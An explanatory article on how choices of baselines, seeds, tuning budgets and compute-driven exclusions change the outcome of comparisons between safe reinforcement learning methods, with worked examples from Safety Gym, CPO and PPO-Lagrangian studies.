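# Baselines, seeds and benchmarks in comparisons of AI safety methods: what is left out, and how it changes the result

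## What a comparison of safety methods consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) also requires that harmful events stay within a limit. Researchers have proposed many methods for meeting this requirement. The usual evidence for a new method is a comparison, in which researchers train it and earlier methods on the same simulated tasks and report which did better. What they leave out, whether out of habit or for lack of computing power or working code, can change which method looks safest.

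In one task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI, a small robot on a flat floor must drive to a goal area, and each time it arrives a new goal appears somewhere else. The robot can drive through circular hazard zones on the floor, but time inside them counts as unsafe. A paper might report that its method gets the robot to its goals more safely than earlier methods do.

That sentence depends on several decisions. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) proposed a method for tasks of this kind in *SB-TRPO* and spelled out their decisions. They chose ten baselines, which are methods run alongside a new one for comparison, and ran them all at the default settings of a public code library. Their main results cover seven tasks. They set the cost limit, the amount of unsafe behaviour they would tolerate, at zero and trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds. They measured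 safety by the average amount of unsafe behaviour per episode and by the share of episodes with none.

A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run, such as the agent's starting point and the actions it happens to try, so "five seeds" means five independent runs. The numbers are arbitrary. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists seeds 42, 123 and 456 for the easy version of a driving task and ten seeds for the hard version.

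### The problem in formal terms

At each step of a simulation, the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns two numbers, a reward and a cost. In the robot task, the reward rises as the robot nears its goal, and the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. An episode is the series of steps from one reset to the next, and the return is the total reward in an episode. The agent's policy, in practice a neural network, turns its observations into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts that network, and a training step is one step of interaction during training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used episodes of 1,000 steps and trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes.

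The standard formal model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The aim is to find the policy that will

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the last step of the episode, E is the average over everything random in the policy and the environment, and d is the cost limit. Ray and colleagues set d at 25, which allows the robot to spend 25 of its 1,000 steps, on average, doing something unsafe.

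Because the limit applies to the average cost over episodes, nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 250 meet a limit of 25 exactly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of writing the constraint. The average over episodes is among the most popular, but some of the others require every episode or even every step to stay within bounds. Researchers disagree about whether the limit, d, should be above zero at all. Ray and colleagues hold that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lower cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. Wagner and colleagues answer that no amount of violation is acceptable where a violation means catastrophe, and that a positive limit confuses the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. Each position seems right for some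 applications. A positive limit seems reasonable when a violation means slightly faster battery wear, but not when it means a collision with a person.

### How a Lagrangian method works

A Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. In place of the return alone, the agent maximises

return − λ × (cost − d)

where λ, the multiplier, says how much return one unit of cost is worth. The difficulty lies in choosing λ. When Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 produced policies that chased reward and ran up enormous costs, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

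Lagrangian methods therefore adjust the multiplier during training, in a loop. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost. It then updates the multiplier:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − d), never below zero

It improves the policy against the new price, using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and starts again.

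Some numbers make the behaviour plain. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start the multiplier at 1.0 and use a step size of 0.035. Take a limit of 25 and suppose the robot's measured cost is 45, then 35, then 15:

- 1.0 + 0.035 × (45 − 25) = 1.70
- 1.70 + 0.035 × (35 − 25) = 2.05
- 2.05 + 0.035 × (15 − 25) = 1.70

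The multiplier rises while the robot's cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. If the multiplier were 0.2 and the cost were 10, the sum would be −0.325, and the rule would set the multiplier to zero. At the third update, the robot is well inside the limit, but the multiplier is as high as it was after the first update because it accumulates past violations. Spoor and colleagues note that this lag can make the cost swing back and forth around the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an agent may also break the limit during learning if the multiplier starts too small, or learn too slowly if it starts too large.

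When the limit is zero, the bracket is never negative, because measured cost is never negative, so the multiplier can only rise or stay the same. Wagner and colleagues note this as a weakness of Lagrangian methods under strict limits. Their choice of limit therefore put the Lagrangian baselines at a disadvantage before training began. They also ran the baselines with a limit of 15. The baselines became much less safe for little extra reward on the easier tasks, and clearly less safe for a modest gain in reward on the harder ones, so the disadvantage does not obviously explain the new method's lead.

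Three methods come up throughout the literature:

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and making several rounds of small improvements from it, with a "clip" that removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20% at a time. It takes no account of cost.
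- PPO-Lagrangian is PPO applied to the penalised objective above, with the multiplier updated as in the worked example. It is the most common baseline in safe RL.
- CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), from Achiam and colleagues, looks at each update for the policy near the current one that gains the most reward while its predicted cost stays within the limit. It works out a new penalty from scratch every time, and if the policy has strayed over the limit and no nearby policy satisfies it, CPO makes an update that only reduces cost.

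Safety comparisons include PPO mainly as a reference point, to show how much reward an agent can get if it ignores the hazards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against reading more into the comparison, because a safe method is expected to cause fewer violations than plain PPO.

### Why the results are hard to read

An ordinary comparison ranks methods by one number, but a safety comparison needs two, one for task performance and one for safety. A method can do well on either by giving up the other. For example, a robot that never moves from a safe starting spot has a perfect safety record but doesn't do its task.

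Ray and colleagues ran PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on all 18 of Safety Gym's constrained tasks and scaled the scores so that PPO gets 1.0 for both return and violation of the limit. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 for return and 0.026 for violation, while CPO scored 0.78 and 0.59. CPO therefore earned about three times the return but violated the limit more than twenty times as much. In such cases, Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't, whatever their returns. This result contradicts the 2017 CPO paper, which Achiam also co-wrote, in which CPO kept to its limits better than a Lagrangian method did. Ray and colleagues infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those used to test CPO before.

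The ranking rule can reverse an apparent win. On a version of the robot task with a cost limit of 10, Spoor and colleagues compared two ways of updating the multiplier. The plain update rule worked through above gave an average return of 6.62, and the other method gave 22.34. But the other method's cost was 27.47, over the limit, while the plain rule's was 9.06, within it. At a limit of 25, the ranking rule failed all three methods tested, even though two exceeded the limit by only about half a unit of cost, which is less than the spread between their own training runs.

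The Wagner comparison shows what "safer" can mean on a harder version of the same task. CUP, in the table, is another of the ten baselines.

| Method | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO (new) | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

SB-TRPO is safer than PPO-Lagrangian and CUP, and less safe than CPO, which hardly does the task. The SB-TRPO paper therefore claims that its method has the best safety among methods that reach a minimum reward, or the best reward among methods that reach a minimum level of safety. No method met the cost limit of zero on this task, though a cost of 18 would have met the usual limit of 25.

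Safety does not always reduce reward by much. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of tasks, shows one episode in which PPO drives straight through the hazards and reaches 33 goals, and another in which a constrained method steers around most of them and reaches 31. Across its 24 settings, the best method depends on whether one counts return or how often the method stays within the safety limit. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of settings but had the highest return of any safe method in only two. P3O, a PPO variant that raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, stayed within it in 71% and had the highest return in eight.

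These problems are worse when harm is rare. Suppose a trained robot enters a hazard in one episode out of a hundred. Over 50 episodes, the number used to calculate each run's figures in the Wagner comparison, there is about a 60% chance of seeing no violation, and the robot would look perfectly safe. Rare events also give the agent little to learn from. Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse cost signals partly explain why no method they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

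### Three kinds of omission

Some omissions are disclosed and justified. Wagner and colleagues say in a footnote that they left out three methods because no public code existed for them. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a set of tests for robots that may refuse instructions, restricts its learned baselines to relatives of PPO "for efficiency and comparability". Readers can weigh such reasons, which are not always conclusive. Tomilin and colleagues wrote their own version of CRPO, one of the three methods Wagner and colleagues left out, so the lack of public code meant extra work but did not rule the method out. An omission can also change the result even when the reason for it is good. Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six tasks to researchers with little computing power, because running all 18 with several seeds is demanding. CPO's return relative to PPO's is 1.02 on those six tasks,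 compared with the 0.78 given above for all 18.

Papers disclose other omissions without giving a reason. Achiam and colleagues trained every combination of robot and task "except for Humanoid-Gather" and did not say why. When Ray and colleagues tested CPO, they left out the original's learned failure predictor, which warns the agent before it reaches an unsafe state, also without giving a reason. This omission matters for interpreting the poor result they reported for CPO. The 2017 experiments suggest that CPO nearly meets its limits without the predictor, but those tasks were easier. The two papers don't show how much the predictor would have helped on Safety Gym, though a reader who notices the disclosure knows to test it.

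The last kind of omission is one that readers cannot detect from the paper itself. A disclosure in the appendix to the CPO paper comes close to an example. Achiam and colleagues tried two step sizes, 0.001 and 0.01, for the multiplier of the rival Lagrangian method, and reported only the results for 0.01, which did better. That choice favoured the rival, and they disclosed it, but otherwise no reader could have known that the other runs existed. If researchers tried twenty settings for their own method and two for the rival without saying so, their tables and graphs would not show it. Readers could find out only from something outside the paper, such as the training logs or another group's attempt to repeat the work.

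## Choosing and tuning the methods to compare against

A new method can outperform others on safety for reasons other than its safety mechanism. The task may have posed little danger, a simple penalty might have worked as well, or the other methods may have been outdated or badly set up. Researchers choose baselines to rule out these explanations, and each baseline they omit leaves one of them possible.

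### What each baseline rules out

Running an unconstrained method, usually plain PPO, shows whether the task is dangerous. If an agent trained without the safety constraint satisfies it anyway, every method will look safe. Ray and colleagues therefore ran unconstrained PPO on Safety Gym, along with its predecessor TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

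The unconstrained method is a more informative baseline when it is the new method with its safety part switched off. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) trained simulated walking robots with a method that learns a model to predict the next few steps and heavily penalises predicted falls. Their four safety baselines learn no such model, so they also ran MBPO, the algorithm their method builds on, which learns a model but applies no penalty. Without MBPO, readers could not tell whether the robots fell less because of the penalty or because the model let them learn from less experience.

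A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for every unsafe event, and it tests whether a method needs anything more elaborate. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large such a penalty must be. Suppose that a robot that has made a fatal mistake can go on earning reward for at most H more steps before it falls, and that after the fall it receives a reward of −C at every step for ever. Reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each later step count for a little less. The mistake earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, while a safe choice earns at least r_min for ever. The safe choice is always better if

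C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, a γ of 0.99 and an H of 10, the penalty C must exceed 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106. A penalty this small is enough because it never stops. The proof assumes an environment without randomness and an agent that has learned the task perfectly, so in most experiments researchers have to find the penalty by searching.

A search over penalties can miss the values that work. Achiam and colleagues found a penalty of 1 too weak for their four-legged robot and 5 too strong, but the only other value they tried was 50, so we don't know how 2 or 3 would have done. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tests six penalties between 0.1 and 1.0 on an agent that crosses a simulated city while avoiding pedestrians. On the larger of the two maps, the agent earned nothing under any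 of the six, although the same agent with no penalty consistently reached its goal. If a workable penalty exists on that map, it probably lies between 0 and 0.1, a range the paper did not test.

Comparing a complicated method with a simple one that has good settings, such as a well-tuned PPO-Lagrangian, tests whether the complicated method's extra parts are worth having. Nearly every paper in the field can include this comparison, because public code exists. The hard part is finding good settings for the simple method.

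The strongest recent method is harder to choose, because the strongest method on one task may do poorly on the next. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) tested a new method, SafeDSR, in simple mazes of one to three rooms. The comparison included two "PID" variants of the Lagrangian method, whose multipliers also respond to the current size and trend of the violation. In the one-room maze, both variants reached the goal safely in over 80% of attempts by the end of training, against about 70% for SafeDSR. They were the only published methods to beat it there, but they fell behind in the two- and three-room mazes. Testing only one of these mazes, or leaving out the PID variants, would have given a different picture of how SafeDSR compares with other methods.

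Finally, researchers can sometimes write a competent controller by hand. In the maze and the simulated city, a route planner with access to the map could find a path around the hazards. The comparison would be unfair, since the learning agents start without the map, but it would show the best return a safe agent can earn and how many violations are unavoidable. Neither paper includes such a planner. In Wagner and colleagues' results, for example, no method met a cost limit of zero on the harder robot task. Without a good hand-written controller, readers cannot tell how much of that failure is due to the task and how much is due to the methods.

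A hand-written controller can also just keep the robot still, which takes almost no compute. On Safety Gym's four-legged robot, this would score about the same as PPO-Lagrangian, which kept its violation of the limit to about 2% of PPO's but had a return of 0.0, scaled so that PPO gets 1.0.

### Reasons for leaving a baseline out

Some omissions come from a lack of computing power, but papers also give reasons that have nothing to do with it.

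The most common reason for leaving out a baseline is missing code. Thomas and colleagues name a method from 2020 that could have served as a baseline and explain that its developers had not released the code. This is a good reason when the published description is too incomplete for others to rebuild the method. A poor reconstruction can do more harm than an omission, because the new method then easily beats a weak version of a respected one. The reason is weaker when the missing method is a small change to a public one. Achiam and colleagues wrote their own Lagrangian baseline and kept it as close to CPO as they could, so that the main difference between the two was how they handled the multiplier. Code may also be released later, so a later paper should check again before giving the same reason. Until the missing methods can be tested, the paper should claim only that the new method is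 safer than the rivals with public code.

Reusing public code can mean reusing another team's choice of baselines. Thomas and colleagues took all four of their safety baselines from the code for the earlier Recovery RL paper and followed that paper's tuning procedure. This saved work and made the comparison repeatable, but a team with its own method to promote had chosen the baselines and supplied their code.

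Another reason for leaving out a method is that it solves a different problem. This reason is valid when the method needs something the new setting doesn't provide. Classical shielding, for example, blocks unsafe actions using a complete model of the environment, so it can't be used where no model exists. But the difference has to exist in the experiments as well as in the theory. Ascari and colleagues describe SQRL, a method that learns to estimate how risky each action is, as similar to their own, but they don't include it among their baselines. They distinguish it partly by its assumption that an unsafe event ends the episode, which they call potentially unrealistic. In their simulated city, however, an episode does end when the agent breaks a safety rule, so SQRL's assumption holds in their own tests. Thomas and colleagues had also run SQRL from public code four years earlier. Adapting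 it to a city grid would have taken some work, but the difference in setting doesn't justify leaving it out.

Lack of space is the weakest reason for omitting a baseline, because appendices have no strict page limit. It is also the most harmless reason for moving results out of the main text. The 2024 paper *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* moved its on-policy baselines, which learn only from experience gathered with the current policy, to an appendix. A baseline in an appendix is still part of the comparison, as long as it ran on the same tasks and the main text says how it did.

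### The reversal over CPO

Results for CPO show how much can depend on how researchers set up a baseline. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept to its limits better than a Lagrangian method did. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite on Safety Gym. As fractions of PPO's results, CPO had a violation of 0.593 and a return of 0.784, compared with 0.026 and 0.24 for PPO-Lagrangian. The use of PPO does not explain the gap, because the Lagrangian version of TRPO, the algorithm CPO builds on, had a similar violation of 0.018 and return of 0.331.

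Part of the contradiction is only apparent. In the 2017 paper, Achiam and colleagues criticised the Lagrangian method for its behaviour during training, but acknowledged that it usually met the limit in the end. On the four-legged robot, for example, cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then rose sharply before the multiplier adjusted. The 2019 violation scores describe the end of training, so the Lagrangian half of the result is consistent with the 2017 paper.

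CPO's poor final result is surprising because in 2017 it had held cost almost exactly at the limit on the simpler tasks. Ray and colleagues also measured the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. CPO's cost rate was 0.646 times PPO's, compared with 0.245 times for PPO-Lagrangian, so CPO didn't make up for its final result by being safer during training.

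Ray and colleagues' own explanation, that their tasks are harder, gets some support from their breakdown by robot:

| Robot | CPO return | CPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (moves on a flat plane) | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car (two driven wheels) | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo (four legs) | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

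CPO did far worse on the four-legged robot, where it broke the limit by more than PPO did. But it also failed on the Point robot, which has two controls, like the simplest robot of 2017, so the difficulty of controlling the robot's body cannot be the whole explanation. The layout may matter more. Safety Gym rearranges its hazards at the start of every episode, whereas the boundary of the safe area never moved in the Circle tasks, which were three of the five tasks in 2017.

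Tuning is a second possible explanation. Ray and colleagues set each method's parameters by hand, used three seeds per task, and warned that their results do not show the best that each method can do. A careless implementation of CPO seems unlikely, since Achiam co-wrote both papers. The tuning in the 2017 comparison is more doubtful. Achiam and colleagues tried two multiplier step sizes for the Lagrangian method, and the larger did better. An even larger one might have improved the results further, and they used the same value on every task. The Lagrangian method was therefore probably weaker in 2017 than it needed to be, though this doesn't explain why CPO failed in 2019.

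Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor. In most of the 2017 experiments, this small network estimated the chance that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and the program added that estimate to the cost. CPO therefore constrained an exaggerated cost, which left a margin for error. Most of the published curves also show this exaggerated cost. In a separate test against the true cost, Achiam and colleagues found that the predictor almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and that CPO nearly met its limits without the predictor.

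The predictor's absence can explain the reversal only if the predictor matters more to CPO than to the Lagrangian methods, which did well in 2019 without one. It plausibly does, because a Lagrangian multiplier accumulates past violations and so eventually corrects a persistent error, whereas CPO starts afresh at each update. If CPO's predictions of cost are consistently too low, it can overshoot every time, and a built-in margin then helps a great deal.

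The settings listed in the two papers suggest another explanation that neither discusses. Both versions of CPO estimated cost from a batch of recent experience, but the batches differed greatly in size. In the 2017 Circle task, each update for the simplest robot used 50,000 steps in episodes of at most 65 steps, or more than 750 episodes. Each update for the four-legged robot used 200 episodes. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps in episodes of 1,000, or 30 episodes, for both of their simpler robots. Noisy estimates from small batches should affect a method that recalculates its penalty at every update more than one that accumulates estimates over many updates. However, CPO still worked for the 2017 humanoid robot with about 50 episodes per update.

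The shifting layouts, the missing predictor and the smaller batches seem more likely than bad tuning to have caused CPO's failure, but the results in the two papers are not enough to tell these causes apart. A small experiment could do so by running CPO on one Point task with and without the predictor, and with small and large batches. The ranking also varies between comparisons. In the Wagner comparison, CPO had less than a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's cost, although it hardly did the task.

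The 2017 result has outlived the contradiction. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) lists it as one of CPO's main advantages that it generally enforces constraints better than methods like the Lagrangian one, and cites the 2017 paper. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds a new method on CPO and introduces it as an algorithm that bounds the worst-case violation at each update. That description is accurate, but the bound is very loose. It says that the expected cost after an update is at most

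d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ caps the size of the update, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action could change future cost in the worst state. With the 2017 settings, a δ of 0.01 and a γ of 0.995, the allowed overshoot is about 5,600 times ε. Discounted at that rate, a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 200. With a limit of 10, the guarantee therefore permits an agent that is unsafe at every single step once ε exceeds about 0.034. The theory is compatible with both the 2017 and the 2019 results, and a paper that cites it still has to run the comparison.

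### Unequal tuning

The CPO papers leave the effect of tuning uncertain. Tomilin and colleagues measured it directly in CRAX, by changing one setting at a time and retraining with three seeds. The most striking result came from PPO's clip, which is part of the ordinary algorithm and has no special connection with safety. Their default of 0.3 came from a code library whose authors had tuned it for robots without safety constraints. On a task called Point Push, in which a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards, lowering the clip to 0.1 had this effect:

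| Method | Return at 0.3 | Return at 0.1 | Cost at 0.1 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which has no clip and controls the size of its updates in another way, had led with a return of 50.3 at a cost of 24.2. With the clip set to 0.1, all three other methods had higher returns than FOCOPS, but only PPO-Lagrangian also kept its cost within the limit. The same paper's main results use the default clip of 0.3, and FOCOPS has a return of 64.3 on this task in those results, compared with 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian.

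The reversal is clear only on Point Push. On a simpler navigation task, the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 33.9 to 37.2, level with FOCOPS, and on a reaching task it brought PPO-Lagrangian close to FOCOPS but not past it. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings also raised its return on Point Push, from 52.8 to 71.2, in a second, longer set of runs. With both methods tuned, PPO-Lagrangian would therefore lead on Point Push by roughly 10 points, whereas FOCOPS leads by a large margin at the default settings.

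On Point Push, tuning PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier would have achieved little, although a researcher who wanted to be fair to the method would naturally tune it, since the multiplier is what makes it a safety method. Across three step sizes for the multiplier, return ranged from 23.7 to 39.4, and even the highest was less than half the return from changing the clip. Tomilin and colleagues found more generally that return depended heavily on the ordinary reinforcement learning settings and much less on the safety-specific ones.

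Girstl and colleagues (2026) tuned SafeDSR for their maze but ran the published baselines on the default settings of OmniSafe, a public library, and they acknowledge that the baselines might underperform as a result. Training the baselines for five times as long did not significantly improve them, and neither did delaying the start of the multiplier's updates. But Girstl and colleagues suspect that the baselines failed in the larger mazes because they explored too little, and settings control exploration. SafeDSR took a random action a quarter of the time. In CRAX, raising the setting that rewards randomness from 0.005 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push from 25 to 70. A similar change might have freed some of the baselines from the corners of the maze where they got stuck.

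SafeDQN, a baseline that Girstl and colleagues built themselves, provides much more convincing evidence for SafeDSR than the default baselines do. It explores in the same way and also uses a Lagrangian penalty, but it lacks SafeDSR's central idea of learning where actions lead separately from how much reward and cost those places carry. SafeDQN did much worse in the larger mazes within the allotted training, but it improved considerably in the two-room maze when it trained for longer, so the comparison supports a claim about speed of learning.

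Ascari and colleagues tuned their Lagrangian baseline carefully, trying four cost limits with four multiplier step sizes on each of their two maps, with three seeds per combination. This sweep makes their result on the smaller map hard to dismiss. The version of their method that learns about safety as it goes had 80% fewer violations there than the baseline. The baseline's average violations ranged only from 77 to 95 across the 16 combinations, so no setting they tried would have brought it close to their method.

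However, they held the ordinary PPO settings fixed throughout the sweep, and CRAX suggests that those can matter most. They also report no sweep for their own method, whose safety-estimating network has a different size, learning rate and update schedule on each map, so readers cannot tell how many trials it took to choose those values.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

These cases suggest a procedure in which researchers set a tuning budget before the final runs and give the same budget to every method, including their own. The budget is the number of trial runs used to look for good settings. The search covers ordinary settings, such as the clip and the learning rate, as well as the safety-specific ones. If a method's best value is at the edge of the range searched, as it was for the Lagrangian step size in 2017, the researchers extend the range for that method and give the others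 the same number of extra runs.

They also decide in advance how to pick the winner of each search, and the rule has to count both cost and reward. The sweep by Ascari and colleagues on their larger map shows why. Three possible rules pick three different versions of the same baseline:

| Rule for choosing settings | Cost limit | Step size | Return | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
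| Highest return | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.610 | 835 |
| Fewest violations | 0 | 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |
| Fewest violations among those that solve the task | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 773 |

Ascari and colleagues used the last rule. The second would have given them a baseline that had a quarter of the violations but never reached its goal, and the first would have given them one with needless violations. The choice of rule can matter much more. PPO-Sauté, a method in CRAX, shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. On the simpler navigation task, one value of a single setting gave it a return of 36.9 at a cost of 99.8, and another gave −0.6 at a cost of 0.2. Selecting on return alone would produce a baseline at four times the cost limit, and selecting on cost alone would produce one that does nothing. If the task has a fixed cost limit, the natural rule is to choose the setting with the highest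 return among those that meet the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none does.

Whatever rule the researchers use to choose among the 16 combinations, the best result will be partly due to luck. In the table above, the chosen combination had 773 violations (standard error 32), and a close competitor, with a limit of 0 and a step size of 0.01, had 817 (standard error 57). The researchers should therefore run the chosen settings again with new seeds and report only those runs.

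Last, the paper lists the baselines and searches that the researchers considered but did not run, with the reason for each omission and the claim it weakens. Girstl and colleagues come close to this in two sentences, and Thomas and colleagues do it for one method in one sentence. Such a statement takes almost no space, and the next group can use it to decide which experiment to run first.

A serious objection to equal tuning budgets is that they favour methods with few settings. If each method gets 16 trial runs, researchers can test 16 values for a method with one setting. For a method with four settings, a grid search can cover only two values of each (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). The more complicated method may therefore lose the comparison even if it would be better when fully tuned.

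To some extent this is as it should be. Anyone who adopts the method will have to tune it too, and if they tune it on a real robot, every bad trial may cause real violations. Ease of tuning is therefore an advantage in a safety method, and giving every method an equal tuning budget tests researchers' claims to have it. Achiam and colleagues, for example, point out that CPO removes the need to choose a multiplier step size, and Thomas and colleagues say their method needs very little tuning.

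The objection has more force when the question is how good a method can be at its best. Researchers can partly answer it by drawing each trial's settings at random instead of from a grid. Sixteen trials then give 16 different values of every setting, however many settings there are, so a method with one setting that matters and three that don't loses very little. Researchers can also report the best result after 4, 16 and 64 trials. If the complicated method overtakes the simple one only at 64, readers can judge the two methods by their own tuning budget.

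Equal budgets have another weakness that is harder to fix, because they equalise only the tuning done after the budget begins. By then the inventors of a new method have usually spent months adjusting it, often on the tasks they will report, while the default settings of competing methods come from other people's work on other tasks. The best remedy is to tune every method on one set of tasks and report results on another, so that no method benefits from its inventors' familiarity with the reported tasks.

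## When a method or task is left out because of its computing cost

Tuning every method fairly multiplies the number of training runs, and few research groups can pay for all the runs they want, so they leave some out. A compute-cost exclusion is the decision to leave a method, a task or a repetition out of a comparison because running it would take too much computing. Readers often cannot tell how good the reason is, because "too expensive" can mean several things. The exclusion can also bias the result, because the tasks that need the most computing may be the ones on which safety methods fail.

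### What "too expensive" can mean

Safe RL researchers usually measure training in environment steps. Ray and colleagues, for example, compare agents trained for the same number of steps. Steps also matter for safety, since a robot learning in the real world can do harm at any of them. But counting steps leaves out the computing done between them. The method of Thomas and colleagues needs fewer real steps because the agent practises inside a learned model, but it uses more computing for each real step.

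Other measures are memory, clock time, and floating-point operations (single additions and multiplications). Clock time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, and researchers usually estimate the number of operations with a formula. These measures can give very different results for the same method. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAT-ReFT, a version of an existing adversarial training method, LAT, that needs less computing. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it resists them. LAT-ReFT freezes the language model and trains a small add-on. On a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it needed 41% fewer operations per training step than LAT and 74% less memory, but only 13% less time. The researchers attribute the small saving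 in time to fixed overheads, such as moving data in and out of memory.

Memory differs from the other measures because it sets a hard limit. LAT's memory use peaked at 56 GB and LAT-ReFT's at 15 GB. A group with a 24 GB graphics card cannot run LAT at these settings, even if it allows more time.

The number of parameters a method trains is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. CAT, another form of adversarial training, adjusts less than 1% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, while LAT adjusts all of them. Yet CAT took 10% more operations per step, because the program must still run the whole model many times to prepare each training attack. He and colleagues used ten rounds of preparation per step for CAT and eight for LAT. By their formula, CAT would take about 8% fewer operations than LAT if both used eight rounds, so which method needs more computation depends on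 the number of rounds.

Tuning and testing often take more computing time than the final training runs. Spoor and colleagues carried out 2,480 runs, which took about 57,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core). They used 2,000 of those runs to try 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight tasks with ten seeds, and only 480 to compare ways of setting the multiplier. For language models, testing can take most of the computing time. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. Their project took about 5,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), of which about 6% went to training the models and 80% to preparing the test attacks.

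A paper that leaves out a method or task as "too expensive" should state how much compute it would need, as a number with a unit. A method can need little compute at one stage, such as training, and much more at another, such as tuning or testing.

### The four-legged robot in Safety Gym

The published Safety Gym tables make it possible to work out exactly what one exclusion would do. Each of the three robots has six of the 18 constrained tasks. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps per task and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million. For one method and one seed, that comes to

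- Point and Car: 12 tasks × 10 million = 120 million steps
- Doggo: 6 tasks × 100 million = 600 million steps

Doggo therefore used 600 of the 720 million steps, or 83%, for a third of the tasks, so a group with a small budget would naturally consider dropping it. Because each robot has the same number of tasks, the average without Doggo is the average of the Point and Car scores. For PPO-Lagrangian's return, this is (0.348 + 0.373) / 2 = 0.36, compared with 0.24 when Doggo's 0.0 is included. The table gives the other results and those for the six-task subset meant for small budgets. As before, PPO scores 1.0 on everything.

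| | All 18 tasks | 12 tasks without Doggo | Six-task subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per method and seed | 720 million | 120 million | 150 million |
| PPO-Lagrangian return | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian return | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| CPO return | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian violation | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| CPO violation | 0.593 | 0.357 | 0.573 |
| TRPO violation | 1.13 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

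Without Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian appears to earn 50% more reward, and CPO's violation falls by 40%. The main conclusion holds, since the Lagrangian methods still keep close to the limit and CPO still doesn't. But one less important ranking reverses. TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeds the limit by 13% more than PPO on the full suite and by 6% less without Doggo.

More seriously, leaving out Doggo hides a finding entirely. The unconstrained methods learned to walk with Doggo and earned high returns, but every constrained method either earned almost nothing or far exceeded the limit. Ray and colleagues concluded that safe walking needed new algorithms. Results from the other 12 tasks alone would suggest that the existing methods work moderately well everywhere.

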